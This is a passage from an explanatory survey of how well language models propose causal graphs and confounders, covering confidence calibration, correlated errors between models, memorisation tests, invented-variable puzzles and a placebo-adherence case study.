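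The procedure affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. GPT-5.4 found 94% of the six weather arrows when the program included the step of listing third variables, and none in any of three runs when it skipped that step. On the protein graph, the full procedure found 53% of the reference arrows and wrongly accepted 21% of the arrows absent from the reference. A rival method that combines GPT-5.4's judgements with a discovery algorithm also found 53%, but wrongly accepted only 6%. In a graph as sparse as Munin1, even a 6% rate would produce far more false arrows than true ones. However, none of the three test graphs had more than 11 variables, and a model might well accept fewer arrows in a sparser graph.

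*CausalDS* (2026) covers stronger models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable, but it tests them as data-science agents rather than on the causal arrows they propose. How often they would propose a wrong arrow is still unknown.

### Four measures of confidence

Wrong arrows would do less harm if a model flagged them. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the arrows it gives a confidence of 80% turn out to be correct. Kumar and colleagues compared four ways of measuring confidence:

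- *Stated confidence* is the percentage that the model writes next to its answer.
- *Token probability* is the probability that the model assigns internally to the word "yes" or "no" as its next word.
- *Agreement across prompts* is the share of the five prompts that lead one model to the majority answer.
- *Agreement across models* is the share of models that give the majority answer to one prompt.

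The table shows two of the several scores calculated for each measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

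| Measure | Brier, smaller models | AUROC, smaller models | Brier, larger models | AUROC, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Token probability | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Agreement across prompts | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Agreement across models | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

Both kinds of agreement did better than the other two measures. Token probabilities were often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong.

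The scores for stated confidence look worse than chance, probably because the prompts and the scoring formula define confidence differently. The prompts asked for the confidence "that A directly causes B", so a model rejecting an arrow with full confidence could reasonably reply "No, 0%". The scoring formula counts that reply, if correct, as a right answer given with no confidence. Llama 3.3 70B's results on Coal Gasifier fit this explanation. With names only, it rejected nearly every arrow and was right about 97% of the time, yet its Brier score was 0.967, which is possible only if it stated a confidence near zero almost every time. The finding about overconfident false arrows avoids this problem because those answers were all "yes". A smaller problem with that finding is that the models may have copied their confidence from the worked examples in the prompts, which all gave values between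 88% and 98%.

For the larger models, agreement across prompts beat both stated confidence and token probability on all six graphs, but six graphs were too few for the advantage to be statistically significant. In the test that Kumar and colleagues used, winning on all six gives a p-value of 2/2⁶, or 0.031. They made six comparisons for each score, and correcting for this multiplies the smallest p-value by six, to 0.19, so more graphs are needed to settle the question.

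When Kumar and colleagues kept only the arrows that appeared under at least four of the five prompts, the larger models' graphs lost 45% of their arrows and precision rose from 0.25 to 0.33. Two-thirds of the remaining arrows were still wrong, and F1 barely changed because the filter also removed some true arrows.

These figures matter for software that turns a model's answers into probabilities. *CausalGuard* (2026) computes the prior probability of an arrow from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", but uses the result only to propose candidate graphs. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (2026) asks the model the same question several times and takes the share of answers that support the arrow. It pulls uncertain shares towards a baseline, leaves confident ones nearly unchanged, and converts the result to log-odds. A share of 0.8 corresponds to odds of four to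 one. If such arrows were right only a third of the time, as in the test above, the true odds would be one to two, and the program would start with odds eight times too high.

An analyst could instead measure a model's accuracy on the problem at hand. *CauTion* does this by running several discovery algorithms and checking the model's answers on the pairs of variables where the algorithms agree. It scores the model separately on whether an arrow exists and which way it points. The method assumes that the model is as accurate on the disputed pairs as on the undisputed ones. This assumption could easily fail, since scientists may have written little about the links that are hard to find in data.

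### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

If five models each had a 28% chance of accepting an absent arrow, and their errors were independent, all five would accept it only 0.17% of the time. On Munin1, that would leave about 60 unanimous false arrows, compared with more than 9,000 if all five always made the same mistakes. Real models fall somewhere in between, but probably closer to the second case. They learn from much of the same text, so if many articles describe a correlation as causal, many models will propose the same false arrow. The five larger models in Kumar and colleagues' test also came from only three families (two from Llama, two from Qwen and one from Gemma).

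Research on other subjects supports this expectation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasters make errors of equal size with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore as accurate as about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are as accurate as about 2.1 independent people. Adding more equally correlated models wouldn't help much, because they can never match more than 1/0.77, or about 1.3, independent models.

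A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

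Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models with shared characteristics. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) checked models including Claude Opus 4.7 on difficult science and mathematics questions and found that models from different companies made the same confident errors more often than chance would explain.

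Agreement within one model is even weaker corroboration. If Gemma gives the same answer to five prompts, the answer is stable but may still be wrong. Nakada and colleagues make the same point about their three personas, which all run on one model and so can't count as three independent experts. Disagreement is more informative because at least one of the conflicting answers must be wrong, so an analyst knows to look again.

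### When the reference graph is itself an opinion

Every score above measures agreement with a published graph, and most such graphs record what experts believed. *Urinary tract infections in children*, which Babakov and colleagues cite, describes how one was built. A core team drafted the arrows from early data and its own knowledge. Specialists in fields such as emergency medicine, microbiology and kidney disease then confirmed, corrected or extended the draft in workshops. The team considered many of the arrows intuitive, so it used moderated discussion instead of a full Delphi protocol, a formal procedure in which experts give their judgements in several rounds.

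Other experts might have drawn a different reference graph. *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* warns that for many medical conditions, even a review of all the evidence won't show which of several graphs is right. It advises researchers to draw each plausible graph and check whether they all lead to the same adjustment set. Benchmarks usually have only one reference graph per subject, and Kumar and colleagues had no estimate of how much experts would disagree about theirs. Only 15% of the medical graphs that Deng and Du examined cited any published evidence for their arrows.

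Even a famous reference graph can have more than one version. The protein graph has 17 arrows in Kitson and Constantinou's test and 19 in Nakada and colleagues' test. A model that reproduced the 17-arrow version perfectly would score an F1 of at most 0.94 against the 19-arrow version.

Mistakes in a reference graph limit what a score can show. Suppose the true graph has 20 arrows, and the experts found 18 of them and added two false ones. A model that proposed the true graph would score 0.90, while one that reproduced the experts' graph, including its mistakes, would score 1.00. A model could repeat those mistakes because it may have learned from the same textbooks as the experts. A difference between 0.90 and 0.95 is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at identifying causes.

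Omissions from the reference graph can't explain the larger models' low scores on Hepar2. Their graphs contained, on average, more than 800 arrows that the reference graph lacks. For most of these to be right, the liver specialists who drew the reference graph, which has 123 arrows, would have had to overlook hundreds of direct causes. Some of the extra arrows may be defensible, since graph-builders also leave out weak links to keep a graph manageable.

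In a simulation, the true causal graph is known. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is rarely the case in real systems, and it provides 1,200 artificial ones for testing discovery algorithms. Most of these would be useless for testing a language model's knowledge, because their variables don't stand for anything, but 100 describe recognisable real-world processes. The graph for each of those 100 is certain to be the one that produced the data, but a model working from the variable names would still be guessing how whoever wrote the simulation thought the process worked.

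## Do models recite the literature or reason about causes?

Current evidence suggests that models do both. They are more accurate about causal relations that their training text mentions often, and about causal graphs old enough to have been part of that text. Stronger models can also work out causes in puzzles whose answers nobody has published. But when a scientist asks about real variables with familiar names, no test yet shows whether the answer came from recall or reasoning. This matters most in new research, because a model that could only recite could not reliably answer questions about a drug or gene that nobody has written about.

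### The causal parrots hypothesis

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for recitation. It starts from the *structural causal model*, which is a causal graph with an equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and from outside influences, which have their own probability distribution. The equation Y = 0.5X + e for inflammation and fatigue belonged to a small model of this kind. The equations let us calculate the effect of an *intervention*, which means forcing a variable to take a certain value.

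Their example is the finding that countries which eat more chocolate per head also have more Nobel laureates per head. In a simplified version, wealth is a common cause of both, but high chocolate consumption and having many laureates each also require a separate second factor. Wealth and the two other factors are each present in half of all countries, independently of one another. A country then has many laureates with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, all of which are wealthy, the probability is 1/2. But if a government made everyone eat more chocolate, the probability would stay at 1/4, because chocolate has no effect on the number of laureates in this version. A table of chocolate and laureate figures can't show whether 1/2 or 1/4 is the right prediction for such a policy.

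A second model could have a single variable, whose value is the graph of the first model written as a grid of zeros and ones. Anyone who sees the grid can tell that chocolate has no arrow to laureates, and so can answer 1/4 without an experiment. Zečević and colleagues call the second model *meta* with respect to the first, because observing its variable is enough to answer questions about interventions in the first. Text can work the same way. A Wikipedia article explaining that air gets colder with altitude records a causal fact about mountains, even though a language model in training is only learning to predict the text. Observation alone generally can't establish what causes what, but a reader can find the answer where other people have written it down.

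Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly if and only if the right answer minimises its training error. They take this to mean that the model is right only when the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it was the best response to the question under the training objective. To prove the conjecture, someone would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the training text, show that those facts are the best answers under the training objective, and show that models give those answers. The team judged the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, and tested only the third.

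Zečević and colleagues put several kinds of question to GPT-3, Luminous and OPT, and later to GPT-4. Some were about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% of the 20 chain questions correctly, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%, although answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly. On five small published graphs, where remembering the graph would have been enough, GPT-4's average F1 ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. Because the models fail to repeat many facts that their training text probably contained, the researchers conclude that they are rather weak parrots.

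These results can't show whether models recite or reason, because a right answer about smoking and cancer fits both explanations equally well and a wrong one is evidence for neither. The conjecture would be in doubt if a model reliably gave right answers about relations that its training text did not contain. GPT-4 arguably did this when it correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things such as "quabs". But the prompt supplied the premises, so GPT-4 only had to apply a familiar pattern of argument. Zečević and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4 had seen the lettered chain questions, since an earlier version of their paper was already online. A defender of the conjecture could reply that the model has read the pattern too, but if general patterns count as recited facts, almost any correct answer would fit the conjecture and no experiment could refute it.

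### Counting causal sentences in the training text

The leading AI companies don't release their training text, so outsiders can't check whether a model has read a particular claim. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) therefore studied OLMo and BLOOM, two models of about 7 billion parameters each whose training text anyone can search, in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*. In OLMo's training text, they found the phrase "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across the relations they checked, exact statements of the correct direction were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

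They then sorted causal relations into bands by how often the text stated them, and measured each model's accuracy within each band. The models were more accurate on relations that the text stated more often. The correlation between frequency and F1 on a set of six published graphs was 0.80 for OLMo and 0.50 for BLOOM. These correlations use band averages, which hide the variation between individual relations and tend to make a correlation look stronger than it is.

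A correlation of this kind is also confounded, because people write more about causal relations that are simple and well established, and a model that reasoned about mechanisms would find those easier too. To address this, Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal relations between things that don't exist, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted sentences about them into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on the result. Accuracy rose with every increase in frequency. Since the relations were meaningless and the researchers chose the frequencies, only repetition can explain the rise. The experiment shows that a model can learn causal claims by rote, but it doesn't rule out other ways of arriving at them.

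Feng and colleagues also found that OLMo's confidence in a correct relation fell as they added more false statements. They kept each correct statement at 1,000 insertions and added up to 1,000 copies of the reverse claim or of a denial. To measure confidence, they asked the same question repeatedly and counted how often OLMo answered "yes". A common misconception in the literature could therefore make a model less confident in a true relation, even where true statements are plentiful.

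The last part of the study is harder to explain as recitation. A downpour, for example, causes flooding in a city with poor drains, but a light shower on well-drained land does not. GPT-4o wrote short scenarios that would strengthen or weaken each causal relation in a set, and 13 human annotators checked them. On relations from the published graphs, GPT-4o then answered "yes" 69% of the time with no scenario, 92% with a strengthening one and 27% with a weakening one. OLMo's answers shifted in the same direction but by less, from 65% to 88% and 42% respectively. A model that only looked up "rain causes flooding" would have given the same answer each time. But a scenario about good drains nearly states the conclusion, so following it requires comprehension more than causal insight.

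In the 2025 version of their study, *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Feng and colleagues conclude that the models have only a limited ability to generalise to new or rare causal relations. Their evidence comes from small models from 2022 to 2024. Nobody outside the companies that make GPT-6 and Claude can repeat the count for those models.

### Can a model complete a famous graph from memory?

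A researcher can run a *memorisation test* without access to the training text, by giving the model a dataset's name or a fragment of the dataset and asking for the rest. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, designed three such tests for causal graphs and gave them to GPT-4. In the first, the model gets the name of the graph and a share of its variables and must list the other variables. In the second, it gets the name, all the variables and a share of the arrows, and must list the other arrows. In the third, it gets a connected piece of the graph and must supply everything else. The share can be 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. The table shows the first two tests at 0%, when the model gets the least information.

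| Graph | F1 for variables, given only the name | F1 for arrows, given the name and the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Four graphs published after 2021 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first column is better evidence of memory. Two of the variables in Earthquake are phone calls from neighbours named John and Mary, which a model could not infer by reasoning about earthquakes. The second column reflects both memory and knowledge, because anyone with some medical training could guess most of the arrows in Asia from the variable names. Still, GPT-4 reproduced Asia perfectly here, whereas its F1 was only 0.50 when Jiralerspong and colleagues used pairwise questions.

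Some of the scores are erratic. GPT-4 listed every variable in Child from the name alone, but when the prompt supplied a quarter of them, its F1 for the others was 0.11. The zeros for the newer graphs are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 scored zero on the arrows of the Alzheimer's graph when it had the full list of variables, yet breadth-first questions about the same variables recovered nearly half of the arrows. Perhaps it refused to complete an unfamiliar dataset. The zeros suggest that it had not memorised these graphs, but we can infer little from them about what it had learned about the diseases.

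### Four newer graphs

Srivastava and colleagues used the newer graphs to test a model on answers it can't have seen. They chose a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in 2021, and graphs that other researchers had built with experts and published later. One graph covers Alzheimer's disease, two cover COVID-19, and one covers bus delays in Sweden. The table shows how GPT-4 scored when given only the variable names.

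| Graph | Variables | Arrows | F1, pairwise | Precision, breadth-first | Recall, breadth-first | F1, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Swedish buses | 11 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 138 | not run | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Breadth-first prompting scored 0.93 on Asia but only about 0.55 on the Alzheimer's graph, seemingly because the model could not rely on memory there. On that graph, GPT-4 did no better than the best data-only algorithm, which scored 0.55. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that earlier work made language models look much better at causal discovery than they are.

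Memory is probably part of the explanation, but the graphs differ in other ways too. The Alzheimer's graph has more than twice as many arrows as Asia. Five experts drew it, and they disagreed substantially, so the final version includes every arrow that at least two of them drew. Any one of those experts, scored in the same way, would presumably have fallen well short of 1.00. Nobody knows the true bus graph, and experts listed only some arrows that must exist and some that can't, so a few of the arrows that GPT-4 got "wrong" may be real.

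A follow-up test doesn't show much of a memory effect either. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the work with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, which were released after the graphs and could have been trained on them. GPT-4 Turbo did somewhat better on Alzheimer's disease and slightly worse on COVID-19 in the lungs. The researchers suggest that the graphs appear too rarely in the training text for a model to memorise them, which is consistent with Feng and colleagues' findings on frequency. A fairer comparison would match old and new graphs for size, subject and expert agreement, so that they differed only in publication date.

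Testing a model on a newly published causal graph prevents it from reciting the whole graph, but it can still recite the individual causal links, because even a new graph consists largely of known facts. The Alzheimer's graph, for example, links age, sex, education and brain volumes, on which there is a large literature.

### Random graphs with meaningful names

Li and Russo built test graphs that nobody had published. Their program generates a random graph with unnamed variables, then searches CauseNet, a huge network of cause-and-effect claims that software extracted from web pages, for concepts connected in the same pattern. For each arrow in the random graph, CauseNet must contain a claim that the concept at the arrow's start causes the concept at its end, and it must contain no other causal claims among those concepts.

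A random graph can match thousands or even millions of sets of concepts. The program ranks the matches and picks one whose concepts belong together, such as virus, fever and fatigue. It avoids vague concepts like "illness" that connect to everything, and it prefers sets in which directly linked concepts are also close in meaning. The team made 54 such graphs with 5, 10 or 15 variables.

Breadth-first prompting, apparently with Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 of 0.63 on graphs with 5 variables, 0.44 on those with 10 and 0.36 on those with 15. At 15 variables, the model's graphs needed 18.8 corrections on average, while the nearly empty graphs from one of the rival algorithms needed 17.0. These results come from a single run per graph and may overstate the model's performance, because another language model was given the true graph when it wrote the variable descriptions.

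Gemini couldn't have recited these graphs whole, which is all Li and Russo claim to have ruled out. Every arrow comes from a claim on the web, so Gemini may well have been trained on each claim separately. It still missed about two-thirds of the arrows in the largest graphs. Some of the arrows counted as false may be correct, because an effect can exist without appearing in CauseNet. The missed arrows are more likely to be real errors, unless the software that built CauseNet misread many of its web pages. Gemini either had not retained the rarer claims or did not produce them when asked.

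### The disguised job-training data

So far the model has worked from names. Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, tested for recitation in a task where the model has data. They needed to know whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could estimate the size of an effect, and tested it on one of the most famous datasets in economics, from a study by Robert LaLonde. In a randomised experiment, a job-training programme raised participants' 1978 earnings by $1,794 on average. Economists have since replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys, to see whether a statistical method can still recover that figure. This is difficult because the survey groups were very different from the trainees. Simply subtracting average earnings makes the training appear to have lowered earnings by $15,205 with one survey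 and $8,498 with the other.

Textbooks and papers repeat the $1,794 so often that a model might give it without analysing anything. Chou and colleagues therefore disguised the data. They resampled the rows, renamed the columns, and added a fixed amount, s, to each trainee's earnings, which changed the true effect to $1,794 + s. They used values of s from minus twice to plus twice the original effect. If an analyst recovered the true effect perfectly, the estimates would rise by a dollar for every dollar of s, a slope of 1, whereas a model that recited the published figure would give the same estimate for every s, a slope of 0.

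With the full dataset pasted into the prompt, the model's estimates had a slope of about 0.8 and were almost never close to $1,794. When the prompt contained only the analysis plan, a small sample of rows and a path to the data file, the estimates followed the shift weakly and didn't centre on $1,794 either. The model seems to have been making up numbers in that case.

The slope shows that the model used the data, but not that it reasoned well about causes. The crude subtraction also has a slope of 1, because adding $1,000 to every trainee's earnings raises the difference in averages by $1,000. With the first survey, the subtraction would still be wrong by $17,000 at every value of the shift. Even when Sonnet 4.6 could write and run its own code, its error was often larger than the true effect. It came reasonably close only inside Netflix's full workflow, which prescribes the method. The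 test also shows only that disguising the data prevents recitation. A model that saw the original column names might still recognise the data and repeat the famous number.

### Puzzles with nothing to recall

If a model can find causes in a system invented for the test, it can't be reciting what people have written about that system. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave such a puzzle to 306 adults and six language models. Certain objects, called "nexioms", switch on a machine when placed on it. The player has four objects and must find out which are nexioms and which of two rules applies. The machine turns on with any nexiom under the OR rule, but needs all of them together under the AND rule. A third of the adults and all of the models could test any combination of objects and stop when they liked.

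With four objects there are 16 possible sets of nexioms, and with two possible rules there are 32 explanations. If each test halved the list, one explanation would be left after five tests. OR puzzles are easier because an object that switches the machine on by itself reveals the rule immediately or almost immediately. If two objects together switch the machine on, the player still has to find out whether one of them would have been enough. The table shows how often each group got both the objects and the rule right.

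| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who ran their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

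GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. In the AND puzzles they solved, GPT-5 ran about ten tests and adults ran about eleven. Samiei and colleagues stress that models lag behind the "top" human players on the AND rule, but they defined those players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. Each model's 24 trials were six different puzzles repeated four times, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

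GPT-5 can't have read which objects would be nexioms, but it may well have read about the puzzle. Psychologists have used a version with "blickets" for decades, and the new name doesn't change the puzzle's structure. A model could have learned from those papers how to approach the search. Students also learn methods from books and apply them to new cases, and few people would call that recitation.

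*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Each round has its own randomly generated structural causal model, which links properties of an imaginary crystal, such as temperature and radiation, to its resonance frequency. The language model receives past measurements and can change some properties of one crystal and observe the results. It must then predict the frequency of another crystal and propose a causal graph. Because the causal links are random, anything the language model remembers about real crystals is as likely to mislead it as to help.

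With six variables and only past measurements, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of rounds, but its causal graphs had an F1 of 0.47. When it could also experiment, the graphs improved to 0.80, while correct predictions fell to 80%. A model can predict the frequency correctly with a wrong graph because it needs only an equation that fits the measurements. An arrow between temperature and radiation could point the wrong way without affecting the prediction, as with inflammation and fatigue.

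Seven-variable puzzles were harder, with 64% of predictions correct. Models often stopped experimenting too soon. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the permitted experiments unused, and failed runs ended with explanations that contradicted the model's own data. Telling the model to check its explanation against the data before answering raised accuracy on four-variable puzzles from 48% to 60%.

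Theory gives reason to expect this gain from experimenting. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, offer a proof that the limits of observational data apply to language models too. A model can't tell apart graphs that generate similar observational data, whether it learns from worked examples, people's preferences between answers or examples in the prompt. To do so, it needs experiments or outside knowledge. PC and human statisticians face the same obstacle when graphs are observationally equivalent, so the proof isn't evidence that models merely recite the literature.

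Other puzzles supply the causal graph and test judgements about it. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared people with four models on graphs with a collider, like the one for the car that won't start, and often got nonsensical answers from GPT-3.5. Dettki, Wu and Rehder later tested more than 20 models on 11 such tasks in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* and found that most models followed the stated rules more closely than people did. People seemed to allow for causes left out of the puzzle. Sticking to the rules is right in a puzzle, but in a real study the unmentioned causes are often the confounders.

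Models are less consistent than people across at least two kinds of causal structure. In *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026), models had to discover by trial and error how a system worked. People in an earlier experiment had succeeded 65% of the time both with a common cause, where one cause has several effects, and with a common effect, where several causes share one effect. GPT and Gemini models did better with the common cause, while Claude models did better with the common effect. We might expect a reasoner that relied on a single general method to do about equally well with both, as the people did.

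Most of the models tested on these puzzles date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can't do. But GPT-5's successes are already evidence against the claim that models can only repeat causal facts they have read.

### When recitation is useful

Srivastava and colleagues point out that recitation would be useful even if models could do nothing else. Most studies combine well-known variables with a few new ones. Suppose a study has nine familiar variables, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and two newly discovered proteins. Of the 55 pairs, 36 involve only familiar variables. A model that had memorised the literature could fill in those 36, and the scientist could spend the time saved on the other 19. Zečević and colleagues also accept that models could give research a head start in this way. Another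 advantage of recited claims is that they should have a source, which the scientist can look for.

The argument is sound, but a true statement such as "smoking causes respiratory disease" doesn't always belong in the graph as an arrow. An analyst has to check each recited claim against the other variables in the study, and Feng and colleagues' flooding example shows that the claim may also depend on the setting. A recited claim may also not be independent of the study's data. The variables in the Alzheimer's graph match some of those in a widely used collection of patient records, so a model's claims about them could come from papers that analysed the same patients. In that case, an analyst who combined the claims with the records would count the same evidence twice.

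The other 19 pairs include those the study was designed to investigate, and for these it matters a great deal whether the model is reasoning. If it has read nothing about a protein, it may still infer a plausible effect from similar proteins, or it may produce an arrow that only sounds right. Existing tests can't show which it has done. Memorisation tests detect memory of a whole graph but not of a single relation, and Li and Russo deliberately built their random graphs from published relations. A model can't solve the nexiom and crystal puzzles by recall, but it also can't use the knowledge of biology or economics that scientists want from it.

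A better test would use real variables and a relation that no earlier text states. Researchers could use experiments completed after a model's training ended, especially those whose results surprised experts, since a model could guess an expected result from the existing literature. They could also train an open model such as OLMo twice, once on all of its text and once without any passage that links certain causes to their effects, and compare the answers. Feng and colleagues have done the reverse by inserting invented relations. Removing real ones would be harder because people can state the same causal claim in many ways, and a search would miss some of them.

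## Can a language model choose the confounders for a study?

An analyst who asks a language model for confounders will probably put the answer straight into a regression. Some mistakes in the list only make the estimate less precise, but others create a false effect or hide a real one. In a test on one clinical trial, models from 2024 called most variables confounders, including most of those that experts had rejected. GPT-5.3, tested in 2026, was better at avoiding harmful variables, but it chose the wrong adjustment set for half of the questions where that choice mattered most.

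### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose a treatment T has no effect on an outcome Y, and the two are independent, each with variance 1. A third variable, C = T + Y + e, is a collider, where e is independent noise with variance 1. If the analyst regresses Y on T alone, the coefficient on T is 0 in a large sample, which is correct.

If a model has listed C as a confounder, the analyst will add it to the regression. Anyone who knows T and C also knows C − T, which equals Y + e. Y and e vary equally, so the best guess attributes half of that sum to Y. The regression therefore predicts Y as 0.5(C − T), or 0.5C − 0.5T, and T now has a coefficient of −0.5. The textbook formula for two predictors gives the same answer. C has a variance of 3 and a covariance of 1 with both T and Y, so the coefficient of T is

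[Cov(T, Y) × Var(C) − Cov(T, C) × Cov(C, Y)] / [Var(T) × Var(C) − Cov(T, C)²] = (0 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (1 × 3 − 1²) = −0.5.

A treatment with no effect now appears to lower the outcome, and a larger sample would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. The table compares this mistake with three others. All noise terms, and all variables without their own equation, are independent and have a variance of 1.

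| Mistake | How the data arise | True effect of T | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for a collider C | C = T + Y + e | 0 | −0.5 |
| Leaving out a confounder U | T = U + e₁, Y = U + e₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Adjusting for a mediator M | M = T + e₁, Y = M + e₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Adjusting for Z, which affects only T, when U is unmeasured | T = Z + U + e₁, Y = U + e₂ | 0 | 0.5 (0.33 without Z) |

Adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it, which here is the whole effect. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a study of fatty liver disease, adjusted for six variables, such as age and smoking, and left out eleven possible mediators, including blood pressure and waist circumference. Both are associated with metabolic syndrome and liver disease, so a language model that looked only for associations would probably have recommended adjusting for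 them.

In the table's last row, holding Z fixed removes a harmless source of variation in the treatment, so the unmeasured confounder accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation. Most other variables that precede the treatment do little harm. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* describes adjusting for between 10,000 and 100,000 pre-treatment patient characteristics, whether or not anyone considered them confounders. The analysts removed variables like Z where they could find them. A long list from a language model is therefore not necessarily bad. The serious mistakes are omitting a real confounder and including a variable that the treatment can affect.

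### Three models and a placebo

The Coronary Drug Project, which ran from 1965 to 1985, tested heart drugs in men who had already had a heart attack. In the placebo group, the death rate was 13.1 percentage points lower among men who took their pills regularly than among men who didn't. An inactive pill should not prevent deaths, so the two sets of men must have differed in other ways. An analysis in 1980 adjusted for some of these differences and reduced the gap to 9.4 points. Later analyses, with better-chosen confounders and better statistical methods, reduced it to 2.5 points.

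Huntington-Klein and Murray used this trial to test GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. They took the confounders chosen by experts from the 1980 analysis, a 2016 reanalysis, and *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation* (Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues, 2024). Murray had worked on the last two. The two researchers then added 60 variables that none of the studies had selected, such as blood type and hair loss, for a total of 172 variables.

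In the direct method, each model was asked whether a variable was a confounder and could answer "not sure". In the indirect method, it was asked separately how the variable was related to taking the medicine and to death. The table shows the share of all 172 variables that each model labelled as confounders.

| Model | Direct question | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 90% |
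| GPT-4o | 72% | 82% |
| o1-preview | 59% | 94% |

When asked indirectly, the models accepted most of the experts' confounders. This alone does not show that they agree with the experts, because a program that labeled 90% of variables as confounders at random would also find about 90% of the experts' confounders. Measuring agreement also requires checking the variables that the experts rejected. With indirect questions, Claude accepted 80% to 86% of the variables that experts had selected and 65% to 74% of those they had rejected. (Both ranges are below its overall acceptance rate of 90%, perhaps because they count only variables that it accepted every time.) At the midpoints of these ranges, Claude's label multiplies the odds that experts would call a variable a confounder by about 1.2. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability rises from 50% to 54%.

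The scoring rule accounts for some of the excess. It counted a variable as a confounder even if the model answered that the variable was statistically related to both pill-taking and death but caused neither. Almost any measurement of a sick person's health is related to their risk of dying, and o1-preview linked all 172 variables to death. The indirect questions also did not let the model answer that pill-taking had caused the variable.

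With the direct question, the models accepted about 70% of the final 2024 list. They were more likely to accept variables that the 2024 experts had dropped than variables those experts had added. Only GPT-4o accepted at least half of the variables added in 2016, all of which were medicines or diagnoses recorded during follow-up. Rejecting these may have been reasonable given the prompt, which referred to "a certain medication X" without mentioning a placebo or heart attacks, and described taking X as a single decision. A diagnosis made afterwards could be an effect of that decision but not a cause of it. In the real trial, however, men took pills for years, so a diagnosis in one year could affect pill-taking in the next.

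The models were also inconsistent. Huntington-Klein and Murray grouped variables by whether a model called them confounders in all, some or none of ten runs. Moving "not sure" from last to first among the three options, with no other change, put 37% of variables in a different group for Claude and 66% for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, 16% of variables switched between "all" and "none". Even with the wording and order unchanged, GPT-4o gave the same answer to the indirect questions in all ten runs for only 40% of variables.

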